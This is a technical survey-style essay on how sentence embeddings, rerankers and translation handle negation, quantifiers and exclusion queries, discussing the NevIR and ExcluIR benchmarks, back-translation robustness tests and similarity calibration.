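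Frias found another such case in a working software system's safety check, which compares an instruction with its rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that scored 0.96 despite telling staff to administer the study drug instead of withholding it. Across two test sets, a faithful rewording scored higher than a negated instruction 43% to 44% of the time, close to chance. It outscored an instruction with a changed quantity or unit only 7% to 16% of the time, and one with "must" changed to "should" at most 13% of the time. The edits were not matched for size and there were only 15 faithful rewordings, so the ordering is more informative than the exact figures.

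### Replacing one quantifier with another

If changed quantities are harder to detect than negations, changes between "all", "most" and "some" might be too. There is much less evidence on these words than on negation. No published study seems to have replaced "all" with "some", "most" or "no" in a large set of sentences and reported how much the sentence embeddings change.

The closest study, *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2022), tested three older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. It compared the words that each model predicted for the blank in pairs of sentences such as "All insects have ___" and "No insect has ___". The predictions should differ, because something that all insects have can't be something that no insect has. Some of the 238 pairs contrasted "all" with "no" and others "all" with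 "some". The most likely word was the same for both sentences in 25% to 27% of the pairs, depending on the model. For 534 pairs that differed in a negation, it was the same in 38% to 46%.

These models appear to have handled quantifiers better than negation, but the comparison is unreliable. Kalouli and colleagues count a shared prediction for "all" and "some" as a failure because "some" often suggests "some but not all". In the logical sense of "some", however, "All insects have legs" and "Some insects have legs" are both true, and "legs" is a good answer to both. Low overlap doesn't necessarily show understanding either, since ALBERT tended to predict similar words for all the affirmative sentences and similar words for all the negative ones, whatever the subject.

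Kalouli and colleagues computed cosine similarities between the vector of the predicted word and the vectors of the other words in its sentence. In the insect example, BERT's predictions of body parts had almost no similarity to "all" or "no", while less relevant predictions such as "died" were more similar to them. They suggest that when a sentence contains words with closely related meanings, those words determine the prediction and the quantifier has little influence. They based this suggestion on individual examples and did not measure how similar two whole sentences are.

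Newer studies address related questions but do not answer this one. *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026) compares the vectors of "the", "no", "few", "many", "most" and "all" in isolation and averages over three models from 2019 or earlier. *Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding* (2024) tests numbers of objects and finds that the sentence encoder SBERT separated "two" sharply from every other number but distinguished three or four poorly from nine or ten. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) applies 24 embedding models to quantities with units, such as "10 kilometers" and "1 meter". Results on numbers may not apply to quantifiers, since an encoder could handle either one well and the other poorly.

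The missing quantifier experiment would be easy to build. Changing one word turns "All of the students passed" into "None of the students passed", "Some of the students passed" or "Most of the students passed", and every version is grammatical. Replacing "All" with "Each" would serve as the control, since it keeps the meaning. Sentence Smith has no quantifier edit, and its Abstract Meaning Representation graphs are poorly suited to one because they don't fully record scope.

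Even a good result on this test would show only that the two sentences differ, not which one follows from the other. "All of the students passed" entails "Some of the students passed", provided that there are any students, but not the other way round. Cosine is symmetric, so the score is the same whichever sentence comes first.

### From similarity to error

The cosines in these experiments can't be compared across models. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine of about 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another. The encoders ranked the pairs almost equally well and differed mainly in how tightly their scores clustered. With all-mpnet-base-v2, 17.5% of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8, compared with 84.5% with gte-base.

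In one of Cao's examples, the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a cosine of 0.97 with its negation in e5-base-v2 and 0.96 in bge-base-en-v1.5. The higher score doesn't make e5 the worse model for negation, because e5 gives high scores more often. In Tacheny's data, 83% of all pairs reached 0.8 with e5 but only 42% with bge. Gaps between scores are hard to compare across models for the same reason. The order of scores within each model can be compared, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. Both models scored the negation above a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96. Error rates that count wrong orderings, like those of Li and colleagues, are therefore safer to compare than average cosines.

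A high cosine also doesn't prove that the embedding lacks information about the changed word. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) computed different embeddings of the same sentence from one model and used them as input for simple classifiers. With Electra, the average of the token vectors and the vector of a special summary token were almost at right angles, yet they worked about equally well on tests of word forms, syntax and meaning. With RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together but performed very differently. They did not test negated sentences, but their result fits Cao's finding that reweighting the dimensions of an embedding improves its handling of negation.

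Two documents with close embeddings can still be ranked correctly, as the nickel example showed, but their closeness limits how far apart a query can score them. If two document embeddings d₁ and d₂ of length 1 have a cosine of c, a query of length 1 can score them at most √(2(1 − c)) apart, which is the distance between them. For c = 0.98 the limit is 0.2. The limit is lower for a query that is on topic. If its cosine with the point midway between the documents' directions is 0.8, it can still score one document up to 0.12 above the other, which is easily enough to rank them correctly. None of these one-word experiments includes a query, so they can't show how often a query's embedding is closer to the right document.

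## Back-translation as a test and as a source of error

Inserting a "not" tests whether a similarity score falls when the meaning changes. The opposite test rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, so the score should stay high. Back-translation is an easy way to produce these rewordings. A program translates a sentence into a second language, the pivot, and then translates the result back. Because the second step uses only the pivot sentence, the new version often has different words or word order. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) describes back-translating documents through Danish. "Highly" came back as "very", and "said the surviving ones" as "said that the survivors", but another sentence came back with a grammatical error.

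Rewordings can also serve as training data. Contrastive training treats a sentence and its back-translation as a matching pair and pulls their embeddings together. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) describes using a language model to paraphrase the query and the document in each training pair, so that the embedding model learns to treat "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse was chased by the cat" as equivalent. If a rewording drops a "not", this training pulls the embeddings of a sentence and its negation together, which shrinks a negation component that is already too small.

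An encoder can easily pass one test and fail the other. One that ignored "not" could be perfectly stable under rewording, and one that reacted strongly to any new word would lower the score for every negated sentence.

Back-translation has two advantages as a control for negation. It usually produces natural sentences, unlike inserting random articles as Keuren and colleagues did, and it tends to change the text less than free paraphrasing. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) used a language model to transform test texts in eight ways. The model returned 5.5% of the back-translated texts unchanged, compared with 0.75% across all eight transformations. In their earlier benchmark, *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025), free paraphrases differed from the originals by roughly four words in five.

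### What rewording does to search and similarity scores

The older evidence comes from search queries. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) reworded 243 queries with ten automatic methods, including back-translation through German. They scored the top ten results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top. The table gives some results for the 43 queries in one of their two collections. The last column is for a language model trained to paraphrase questions.

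| Ranking method | Original queries | Back-translated | Paraphrased by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.480 | 0.396 | 0.472 |
| BERT reranker | 0.645 | 0.547 | 0.640 |
| T5 reranker | 0.700 | 0.606 | 0.705 |

These averages understate the effect of back-translation. Penha and colleagues judged only 23 of the 43 back-translated queries valid and kept the original wording for the rest. If T5's whole loss comes from those 23 queries, it averages about 0.18 per query. The other 20 were not all distortions, since exact copies of the original also counted as invalid.

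The paraphrasing model did almost no harm, so rewording alone can't explain the losses. BM25 only matches words, so its lower score means that back-translation replaced more of the words that mattered for the search. Back-translation also sometimes changed the meaning. A question about "durable" medical equipment became one about "sustainable" medical equipment, which Penha and colleagues list as a valid variation. A ranker that returned pages on environmentally friendly hospital supplies would answer the new question correctly but still lose points.

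Much of the loss in ranking quality comes from the first stage of the search. Across all ten kinds of variation, the valid queries lowered nDCG@10 by about 20% on average. The loss was about 9% when BM25 selected the candidates with the original query and only the rerankers used the new wording.

Newer embedding models are still sensitive to wording. In PTEB, Frank and Afli paraphrased nine English collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They then measured the rank correlation between the human ratings and the cosine similarities from five embedding models, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Paraphrasing lowered the average correlation by 3.9 points, and individual models lost 1.7 to 5.1. Larger models were not more stable. Among three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, the smallest lost 4.2 points and the largest 5.0.

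HTEB extended the test to 16 models and 32 datasets. On the English datasets, all eight transformations, including back-translation, lowered scores by a statistically significant amount. But back-translation changed the models' ranking least, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between the original and new rankings, compared with 0.71 for paraphrasing. Back-translation is therefore a mild test of robustness, and a model that passes it may still fail on freer rewordings.

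Translation also affects NLI scores. Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024), in *XNLIeu*, machine-translated an English NLI test into Basque and had professionals correct the result. XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual model they had trained only on English examples, labelled 75.4% of the pairs correctly in the raw translation and 81.1% in the corrected version. The model was the same both times, so the 5.7-point difference came from problems in the raw translation. Some of these were awkward Basque, but others reversed the meaning. For example, "No, I live off campus" had become "I don't live off campus". Translating the test back into English could have introduced further errors.

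### How often translation loses a negation

A high average human rating for back-translations can hide rare reversals of meaning. In HTEB, three people rated each of 100 English examples for how well it had kept the meaning while changing the text, and the average was 4.10 out of 5. The average would be the same if five examples had reversed the meaning and received a 1, while the other 95 averaged 4.26. Back-translations with lower ratings tended to have embeddings further from the original (a rank correlation of −0.47). Frank and Afli connect this with the unchanged copies, whose embeddings don't move at all. It may also mean that the embeddings partly reflected real changes in meaning.

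In *It's not a Non-Issue*, Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) compared human quality scores for machine translations of sentences with and without negation, using entries in 17 translation directions from the 2018 and 2019 rounds of an annual competition. One translation turned a sentence telling people not to run for office if they can't take criticism from voters into a statement that such people are candidates.

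Hossain and colleagues report that negation reduces translation quality by more than 60% in some directions. Quality is scored in standard deviations from each rater's average, and many scores are close to zero, so a small drop can be a large percentage. From Turkish into English, the best system scored 0.045 overall and 0.014 on negated sentences, a fall of 69% but only 0.03 standard deviations. From English into Turkish, the score fell 66%, from 0.277 to 0.094, a drop six times as large. From Finnish into English, negated sentences scored 46% higher than average. Negation clearly made translation harder in some directions, but these percentages don't show how many sentences lost a "not".

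In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) counted errors by hand and found that their systems translated negation correctly in 95.7% of cases from English into German and 94.8% from German into English. The figures were 93.4% from English into Chinese and 91.7% from Chinese into English. If errors in the two steps are independent and never cancel out, a round trip keeps the negation correct in 0.957 × 0.948 ≈ 91% of cases through German and 86% through Chinese. Not all of these errors reverse the sentence's meaning, since some attach the negation to the wrong words or to a mistranslated verb, but the most common error in three of the four directions was leaving the negation out.

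*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, October 2026) tested six open language models on 216 sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, each in an affirmative and a negated version. A stronger language model judged whether the main clause of each translation kept its polarity (affirmative or negated). Polarity was kept in at least 97% of cases from English and at least 93% into English, with slightly lower rates for negated sentences. Multiplying the two minimums gives about 90% for a round trip, which is pessimistic for current systems because it combines the weakest results and the largest model tested had only 12 billion parameters.

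In another way, the test was easy, because Nguyen and colleagues used only plain verbal negation, such as "did not testify". They removed sentences whose negation might have a different scope in another language and did not test cues like "fail" or "lack". Their result makes back-translation a reasonable control for sentences with a simple "not", provided someone checks the output, but it does not show that back-translation is reliable for "not all" or "except".

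### A quantifier that changes on the way

Quantifiers can change in back-translation even when each translation step seems reasonable. German "einige", for instance, can come back into English as "some", "several" or "a few". Cui and colleagues note that languages have different sets of quantifiers and that speakers of English, French, Slovenian and German differ on the numerical limits of words like "some". *Cross-Linguistic Variation in the Meaning of Quantifiers* also reports systematic differences between languages in two experiments.

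Translation can also change the scope of a negation. In English, "The filter does not remove lead and mercury" can mean that the filter removes neither metal or that it fails to remove at least one of them. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the corresponding sentence in Hungarian, Russian or Italian has only the "neither" reading. A word-for-word translation through one of these languages can therefore change the second meaning into the first, which is a stronger claim.

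Cao, Li and colleagues (2020) designed *SemMT*, a tool that uses round-trip translation to find such errors. They found quantifiers in 12.5% of 3.8 million sentences from news, web pages and parliamentary debates, so the problem is not rare. One of their examples, from Google Translate, shows how such an error can mislead a test of embeddings. In the English sentence, "more than half a million of the 5.4 million children" who died in 2017 died from diarrheal disease. In the Chinese translation, more than half of the 5.4 million did, which raised the claim from over 0.5 million deaths to over 2.7 million.

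Suppose a robustness test uses an accurate translation of the Chinese back into English, and a model passes if the cosine between the embeddings of this translation and the original is at least 0.90. Encoder A's embeddings reflect the difference in meaning between the two, and their cosine is 0.85. Encoder B's embeddings reflect only the topic, and their cosine is 0.98. The test fails A as unstable and passes B, although A's lower score is correct.

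Lost negations distort the totals in the same way. If nine out of 100 negated sentences lose their "not" on the round trip, an encoder that responds correctly to negation should fail on those nine. An encoder that ignores "not" can pass on all 100, so a perfect score on negated sentences would suggest that the encoder ignores negation.

### Checking a rewording

A high similarity score can't show that a rewording kept its meaning, because the test is meant to examine those scores. In another example from Cao and colleagues, the sentence encoder SBERT gave a similarity of 93% to two sentences that differed in that one had "at least" where the other had "at most".

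An NLI model offers a more independent check. It should find that the original and the rewording entail each other. Testing only whether the rewording entails the original would miss this error, because if more than half of the 5.4 million children died from diarrheal disease, then more than half a million did. The original does not entail the rewording. Testing for contradiction, as Li and colleagues did to confirm that their edits had changed the meaning, would also miss the error, because both sentences could be true. The two-way check does not apply directly to search queries, which make no claim, and NLI models make mistakes with negation and quantifiers themselves. If the NLI model and the encoder are insensitive to the same words, the bad rewording stays in the test.

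Counting negation cues and quantifiers before and after the round trip takes much less effort. It catches a dropped "not", but it also rejects good rewordings. Nguyen and colleagues used a list of negation markers to check translations of short Chinese sentences into English. Translations of 49 negated sentences failed this check, and 44 of them used a negative prefix or an opposite, such as "unclear" for "not clear". Tang and colleagues found that about 17% of the sentence pairs in their Chinese–English training data had a negation cue on one side only. Counting also misses changes that leave the cues in place, as in the sentence about child deaths, where both versions contain "more than half".

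People can check a sample of translated pairs, but they disagree about labels even when the translation is correct. *XNLI* (2018) translated English NLI pairs into 14 other languages. New annotators recovered the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones, so most of the disagreement did not come from translation. In *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak benchmark, an annotator relabelled 100 machine-translated pairs and disagreed with the original label on 11. A second annotator attributed two of these to the translation, six to mistakes by the first annotator, and three to labels that had probably been wrong in English. With two translation errors in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

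Checking only a sample also leaves any bad items outside the sample in the test. One remedy is to read every rewording that received a low similarity score, which would show that encoder A's low score in the example above was correct. This would not catch encoder B's mistake, which was to give a high score. Catching such mistakes requires reading high-scoring rewordings too, starting with those on which the encoders disagree most.

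## Ranking two documents that differ in a negation

One-word edits show how close a sentence and its negation lie, but a search engine has to rank the one the user wants first. NevIR, the benchmark with the two nickel paragraphs, tests whether a model can do this. It gives the model a query and two nearly identical paragraphs, only one of which answers the query, then repeats the test with a second query that only the other paragraph answers.

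### Building the pairs

The paragraphs come from CondaQA, which *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes as an English reading test with 14,182 questions and more than 200 negation cues. To build CondaQA, people took natural paragraphs that contain a negation and edited each one in three ways: they reworded the negation, changed its scope or removed it.

Scores on CondaQA show why such edits are useful. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, list results for BERT-large, which answered 46.3% of the questions correctly after training on the task. It answered every question in a group correctly 44.2% of the time when the edit only reworded the negation, 14.8% when the edit changed the scope, and 12.4% when it removed the negation. A model that overlooks the edit gives the same answers before and after, which is fine for a rewording but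 often wrong for the other two.

Weller and colleagues needed paragraphs with different meanings, so they dropped the rewordings and kept 2,556 pairs. The paragraphs average about 115 words, and the two in a pair typically differ in five to ten words, which is a larger change than a single inserted "not".

Twenty-eight workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then wrote two queries for each pair. Each query had to identify its subject clearly enough to find the paragraph in a large collection, and only one paragraph in the pair could answer it. In pilot rounds, workers tended to copy words that appeared in only one of the paragraphs, which would have let a model succeed by matching words. Weller and colleagues therefore banned those words from the queries.

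For the nickel pair, the banned words were "except", "throughout", "elsewhere" and "Americas". The first query was "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?", and the second asked which countries did. The first paragraph answers the first query with the United States and Canada, and the second paragraph answers the second query with the same two countries. The second label is debatable because the first paragraph might also satisfy someone asking the second query. It names no country that switched, but it says the switch happened everywhere except in those two.

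### Why both queries have to be right

Suppose a model ranks the first nickel paragraph higher for both queries, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. If each query counted separately, a model that did this for every pair would score 50%, the same as random guessing, while ignoring the negation. Weller and colleagues noticed in early tests that models tended to do this, so they use pairwise accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model orders the paragraphs correctly for both queries. Under this measure, a model that always prefers the same paragraph scores 0%, and random guessing scores ½ × ½ = 25%.

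For a bi-encoder, a little algebra shows what success requires. Let q₁ and q₂ be the embeddings of the two queries, and d₁ and d₂ those of the matching paragraphs. Let m be the average of the two queries, (q₁ + q₂)/2, and h half their difference, (q₁ − q₂)/2. The model gets the pair right exactly when

h · (d₁ − d₂) > |m · (d₁ − d₂)|

The right-hand side is how much higher one paragraph scores on what the queries share, such as nickel and countries. The left-hand side is the effect of the difference between the queries. If the first paragraph's advantage is 0.03 and the effect is 0.01, it leads by 0.04 on its own query and still leads by 0.02 on the other, where it should rank second. With an effect of 0.05, the leads would be 0.08 and −0.02, and the ranking would be correct for both queries.

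*NSFL* (2026) reports both per-query and per-pair accuracy for some widely used encoders. BGE-Large ordered the paragraphs correctly for 61.1% of the queries but for both queries in only 25.6% of the pairs, so it preferred the same paragraph for both queries in about 71% of the pairs and got both orders wrong in about 3%. Random ordering would give 50% and 25%. BGE-Large's pairwise accuracy is almost the same as chance, but when it did change the order between the two queries, the change was correct nearly 90% of the time. Its embeddings respond to the negation, but usually too weakly to overcome its preference for one of the paragraphs.

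### The results of 2023

Weller and colleagues tested models that had not trained on NevIR. Only some of the cross-encoders did better than random ranking.

| Type of model | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 2.0% |
| Word weights set by a neural network (SPLADE) | 8.0% to 8.7% |
| Bi-encoders | 6.8% to 11.1% |
| Late interaction (ColBERT) | 13.0% to 19.7% |
| Cross-encoders | 22.4% to 50.6% |

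Part of the cross-encoders' lead comes from size. MonoT5, the best of them, scored 27.7% with 61 million parameters and 50.6% with 2.85 billion. But a cross-encoder with 110 million parameters, about as many as most of the bi-encoders, still reached 34.1%. It was trained on an NLI version of a question-answering test, and Weller and colleagues suggest that the negation in NLI data helped.

TF-IDF scored 2% mostly because queries could not use words unique to one paragraph. When no query word separates the two paragraphs, word counts give them nearly the same score, and the paragraph with a slight advantage, such as being shorter, ranks first for both queries. Weller and colleagues attribute the few successes to partial matches that the ban missed, such as "version" and "versions". The 2% is weak evidence of how TF-IDF performs in ordinary searches, where people can type "except".

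ColBERT's low scores have a different cause. Weller and colleagues examined the token matches behind ColBERTv1's MaxSim scores in a sample of pairs and found that no query token had a negation word as its best match. In one example, the query's "not" matched "usually", while the decisive word, "rather", was not the best match for any query token. When ColBERT did rank a pair correctly, the ranking must have depended on other words that differed between the paragraphs, or on the negation's effect on the vectors of neighbouring tokens. After training on NevIR, "not" did match "rather", so the failure is not inherent to MaxSim.

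The bi-encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 8.1% on NevIR, although Li and colleagues had found it robust across all five of their sentence edits. They tested it on pairs of short sentences, whereas in NevIR it must compare a question of about 11 words with a paragraph ten times as long, most of which has nothing to do with the negation. A good result on edited sentences is therefore weak evidence about search. The architecture explains at most part of the low score, because *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports 40.6% for the same encoder after training on generated negations.

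### Newer models

Van den Elsen and colleagues repeated most of these tests in 2025 and came within 0.3 percentage points of every original score. They also tested newer models, including listwise rerankers, which are language models that receive all the candidates in one prompt and return them in order. The table shows some of their results and one from *Rank1*, in which Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained rerankers to reason in writing before judging a document.

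| Model | Type | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | Bi-encoder | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Bi-encoder | 39.0% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Cross-encoder | 43.5% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| Rank1-32B | Reasoning reranker | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | Listwise reranker | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Listwise reranker | 77.3% |

Every type improved, but size alone does not explain the gains. GritLM and RepLlama, a bi-encoder that scored 13.0%, both have 7 billion parameters. The Jina reranker has only 278 million but did twice as well as RankLlama, which has 7 billion and scored 31.6%. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that Jina's training data contained more or better examples of negation, but the company hasn't published it.

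Listwise rerankers have an advantage in this test because they process both paragraphs together and can pick out exactly where they differ, whereas other models score each paragraph separately. Written reasoning seems to make up for the lack of direct comparison. Rank1-32B scores one paragraph at a time and still matches GPT-4o. The smallest Rank1 model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 65.1%, against 31.6% for RankLlama at the same size. Both were trained on MS MARCO queries, but they started from different language models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

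Scores for the embedding models of 2026 are scarce, and those that exist often measure something else. Tan and Blanco, for instance, turn NevIR into a multiple-choice question with one query and two paragraphs. Guessing scores 50% on this version, as does a model that always picks the same paragraph, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table. The 77.3% for o3-mini is also old, as much stronger language models have appeared since early 2025, and these results don't suggest that 77.3% is their limit.

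### How high a perfect model could score

Weller and colleagues put human performance on NevIR at 100%, based on three people who each ranked ten randomly chosen pairs correctly. Ten pairs are too few to support that figure. If a quarter of the pairs in NevIR had no clear right answer, a random sample of ten would still contain none of them about 6% of the time.

Later checks found doubtful cases. GPT-4o and o3-mini both failed on a query about whether an event was officially organised, where artists were invited to formal exhibitions in one paragraph and informal ones in the other. Van den Elsen and colleagues consider this item difficult because it requires knowledge of the world as well as of negation, but it may equally have no single right answer.

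*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check, a human review of 76 queries from NevIR's validation set. The review found one paragraph clearly better for 53 queries, a tie for 19 and no settled judgement for four. Of the 53 clear preferences, 52 could be compared with the official label, and 47 agreed with it. Bian and colleagues had already worked with these queries and don't offer the review as a replacement for the official labels. But if even half of the ties are real, some of the gap between 77.3% and 100% is noise in the benchmark.

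On a pair without a clear answer, a model can match the label only by luck or by learning how the annotators tended to decide. When van den Elsen and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 70.1% to 76.9%, but Mistral-7B's fell from 46.3% to 39.0%. GPT-4o may have learned something about negation from the examples, or just what counts as relevant in this test.

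NevIR has no matching set of document pairs that differ in something other than a negation, such as a date. Van den Elsen and colleagues point out that, without one, a low score could partly mean that a model handles this kind of text badly, not just negation. The one-word experiments needed controls for the same reason.

### From two documents to a whole collection

A test with two documents can't measure recall, which is whether a search finds the right document at all, as Weller and colleagues acknowledge. Pairwise accuracy also doesn't closely follow ordinary ranking quality. In their *Rank1* experiments, Weller and colleagues corrected the relevance judgements of DL19, a standard search test, and RankLlama-7B then scored slightly higher than MonoT5-3B (nDCG@10 of 0.769 against 0.748). On NevIR it scored far lower (31.6% against 50.6%). Van den Elsen and colleagues regard this mismatch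 as a weakness of the metric, but it is also a reason to have a separate test, since a standard benchmark would not have shown the difference. The mismatch also means that a NevIR score alone isn't enough to choose a search model.

Bian and colleagues measured retrieval and ordering together. They searched a single collection of 2,081 test paragraphs by combining the results of an embedding model from the Qwen3 series, a sparse neural model and BM25. The combined search found both paragraphs of the pair for 99% of the queries. On average, the right one was at rank 4.0 and the wrong one at rank 4.2, and pairwise accuracy was 10.8%. The paragraphs were easy to find in a collection this small, so nearly all the difficulty was in ordering them.

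Rerankers then reordered the top 20. With bge-reranker-v2-m3, pairwise accuracy rose to 43.4%, almost exactly the model's score in the two-document test. This is expected, because the model scores each paragraph separately and the other candidates can't affect those scores.

The language model Qwen3-14B reached 59.0% by grading each paragraph from 0 to 4. When it gave the two paragraphs different grades, their order was right 92% of the time. For 27% of the queries it gave both the same grade, usually the top one, and the paragraphs kept their order from the first search, which was right only about half the time. These ties account for 61% of its remaining failures. The top grade required a paragraph to explicitly meet every condition in the query, so in most of the ties Qwen3-14B had missed the difference between the two.

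Bian and colleagues also trained a small ranker only on NevIR pairs, without other documents from the collection. This raised pairwise accuracy from 10.8% to 21.2%, but the right paragraph fell from an average rank of 4 to 92. The ranker usually placed both paragraphs too low for users to see.

A benchmark from November 2026 seems to reverse the results of NevIR, where simple word matching came last. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to edit documents in six search collections so that each edited copy denied one claim in the original. They compared the scores of the original and the copy wherever a search method had retrieved both among its top 1,000 results. Of 63,372 pairs, this left 28,952 for BM25 and more than 43,000 for each of two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and jina-embeddings-v5. When the edit changed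 less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of cases, Qwen3 in 58% and Jina in 56%. Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 tells the two versions apart much better than the embedding models do.

However, the two benchmarks test different things. The queries in this one are topics, and its scoring counts both the original claim and its denial as relevant, so preferring the original doesn't make a search more accurate. BM25 also scores longer documents slightly lower, and adding a "not" makes a document longer. That alone could produce a steady preference for originals, regardless of meaning. When a query doesn't ask for one side, nearly equal scores are arguably correct.

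When originals and copies competed in one list, Qwen3 placed both versions in the top 1,000 for 69% of all 63,372 pairs and Jina for 66%, but BM25 did so for only 42%. The embedding models were thus more likely to pass both the claim and its denial on to a reranker, the stage where current models can tell them apart.

### Kinds of negation that the pairs leave out

A NevIR score also depends on which negations the benchmark contains. Petcu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the 225 validation pairs by the types in their taxonomy. They found 79 pairs with a plain "no", "not" or "none", 54 with affixal negation, 44 with implicit negation and 31 with no negation that the method recognised. All the other types together, including exceptors, quantifiers and opposites such as "fast" and "slow", made up the remaining 17 pairs, or 8%.

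These counts are approximate. For most types the method uses only the queries, so it would probably classify the nickel pair as plain negation because the first query contains "not", although the decisive word in the paragraph is "except". When Petcu and colleagues tested the method on generated examples whose type they knew in advance, it classified about 87% correctly. Despite these errors, NevIR clearly provides little evidence about "all" and "some".

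To cover every type, Petcu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini generate two datasets from Wikipedia pages on 100 topics. GPT-4o-mini took a passage that contained the required type of negation, or added the negation to a passage, and wrote a query for it. For the "controlled" set (1,479 items), it then removed the negation from both the query and the passage. For the "free" set (1,505 items), it removed the negation from the query only and wrote a new passage to answer the changed query. As in NevIR, a ranking model has to order the two passages correctly for both queries.

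BM25 and most single-vector models did badly on every type in the free set, while nearly all the cross-encoders did well. ColBERT also did well, even though it scored 13% to 20% on NevIR. Models generally scored higher on the free set than on NevIR. One reason may be that the generated passages are only about 35 words long, so a negation makes up more of the text.

The labels are less reliable than NevIR's. Two people checked each item in a 5% sample, and their pairwise accuracy was only about 66%. A model that scores above that agrees with GPT-4o-mini's labels more often than people do, which is not necessarily an improvement. Some of the quantifier items are also flawed. One type contrasts "some movies with Tom Hanks" with "some movies without Tom Hanks". These phrases don't conflict, because both kinds of movie exist.

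Exceptors were harder than every other type, and human annotators also disagreed most on them. The structure of the test may be the reason. Anything that answers "films with Tom Hanks besides *Forrest Gump*" also answers the plain query "films with Tom Hanks", so both passages can be relevant to the plain query and neither order is wrong. Pairwise accuracy works for a statement and its denial, but when one query excludes something, the test needs to count only that query.

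## Queries that exclude something

In NevIR, the negation that decides the ranking is usually in the documents. It can also be in the query, as when someone asks for flowers besides tulips. A good answer may contain no negation, since a page about daffodils doesn't need to state that they aren't tulips. The query, however, mentions tulips, which the searcher wants to exclude.

### Why naming something brings it back

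Suppose a query's embedding is roughly the sum of the vectors for the things it mentions. Let the three numbers in a vector stand for flowers, tulips and daffodils. A page about tulips is at (1, 1, 0) and a page about daffodils is at (1, 0, 1).

| Query | Embedding | Tulip page | Daffodil page |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flowers" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| "flowers besides tulips", tulips added | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.95 | 0.63 |
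| "flowers besides tulips", tulips subtracted | (1, −0.5, 0) | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The two pages tie when the query doesn't mention tulips. If the query excludes tulips but the encoder adds a positive component for "tulips", the tulip page ranks first, which is worse for the searcher than a tie. To rank the pages correctly, the encoder has to make the tulip component negative, just as a caption that excludes a dog needs a negative dog component.

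Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer a proof in *ExcluIR* that bi-encoders do poorly on such queries when the wanted document A and the unwanted document B have similar embeddings. They assume that the two documents have a cosine similarity above 1 − ε, with ε below about 0.17, and that the opposite query, "B but not A", scores B at least 1 − ε above A. They derive that "A but not B" also scores B above A.

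These assumptions contradict each other. If two documents have a cosine above 0.83, the earlier limit of √(2(1 − c)) means their scores for any query differ by at most 0.59, but the proof requires a gap of at least 0.83. The proof therefore doesn't apply to any possible encoder, and evidence for a pull towards B has to come from experiments.

### One wanted and one unwanted document

ExcluIR is mainly a test collection. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of related documents from HotpotQA, whose questions each need two documents to answer. ChatGPT wrote a query that suited both documents in a pair, then revised it to exclude information from one of them. Seventeen workers checked 4,000 of these queries, correcting some and discarding others. The final collection has 3,452 queries and 90,406 documents. One query is for a film starring Paul Walker other than the Christmas drama *Noel*. The wanted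 document is Walker's biography, and the unwanted one is the page on *Noel*.

The main score is the share of queries for which the wanted document ranks above the unwanted one. Random ranking scores 50%, and a model that ignores the exclusion can score about the same because each pair has only one query. The table shows 2024 results for models that had not trained on exclusion queries from this collection.

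| Type of model | Wanted document ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 53.5% |
| Generative retrieval (the model writes out a text that identifies the document) | 49.0% to 62.5% |
| Late interaction (ColBERT) | 52.9% to 60.0% |
| Bi-encoders | 53.6% to 69.0% |
| Cross-encoders | 50.3% to 70.9% |

Cross-encoders barely outperformed bi-encoders here, although they were far ahead on NevIR. The bi-encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 69.0%, and the cross-encoder MonoT5-3B scored 70.7%.

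ColBERT's MaxSim scoring is poorly suited to these queries. In one example, a query excluded the band the Decemberists. The word "excluding" matched nothing in the unwanted document very well, but the band's name matched strongly, so naming the band raised the score of the document about it.

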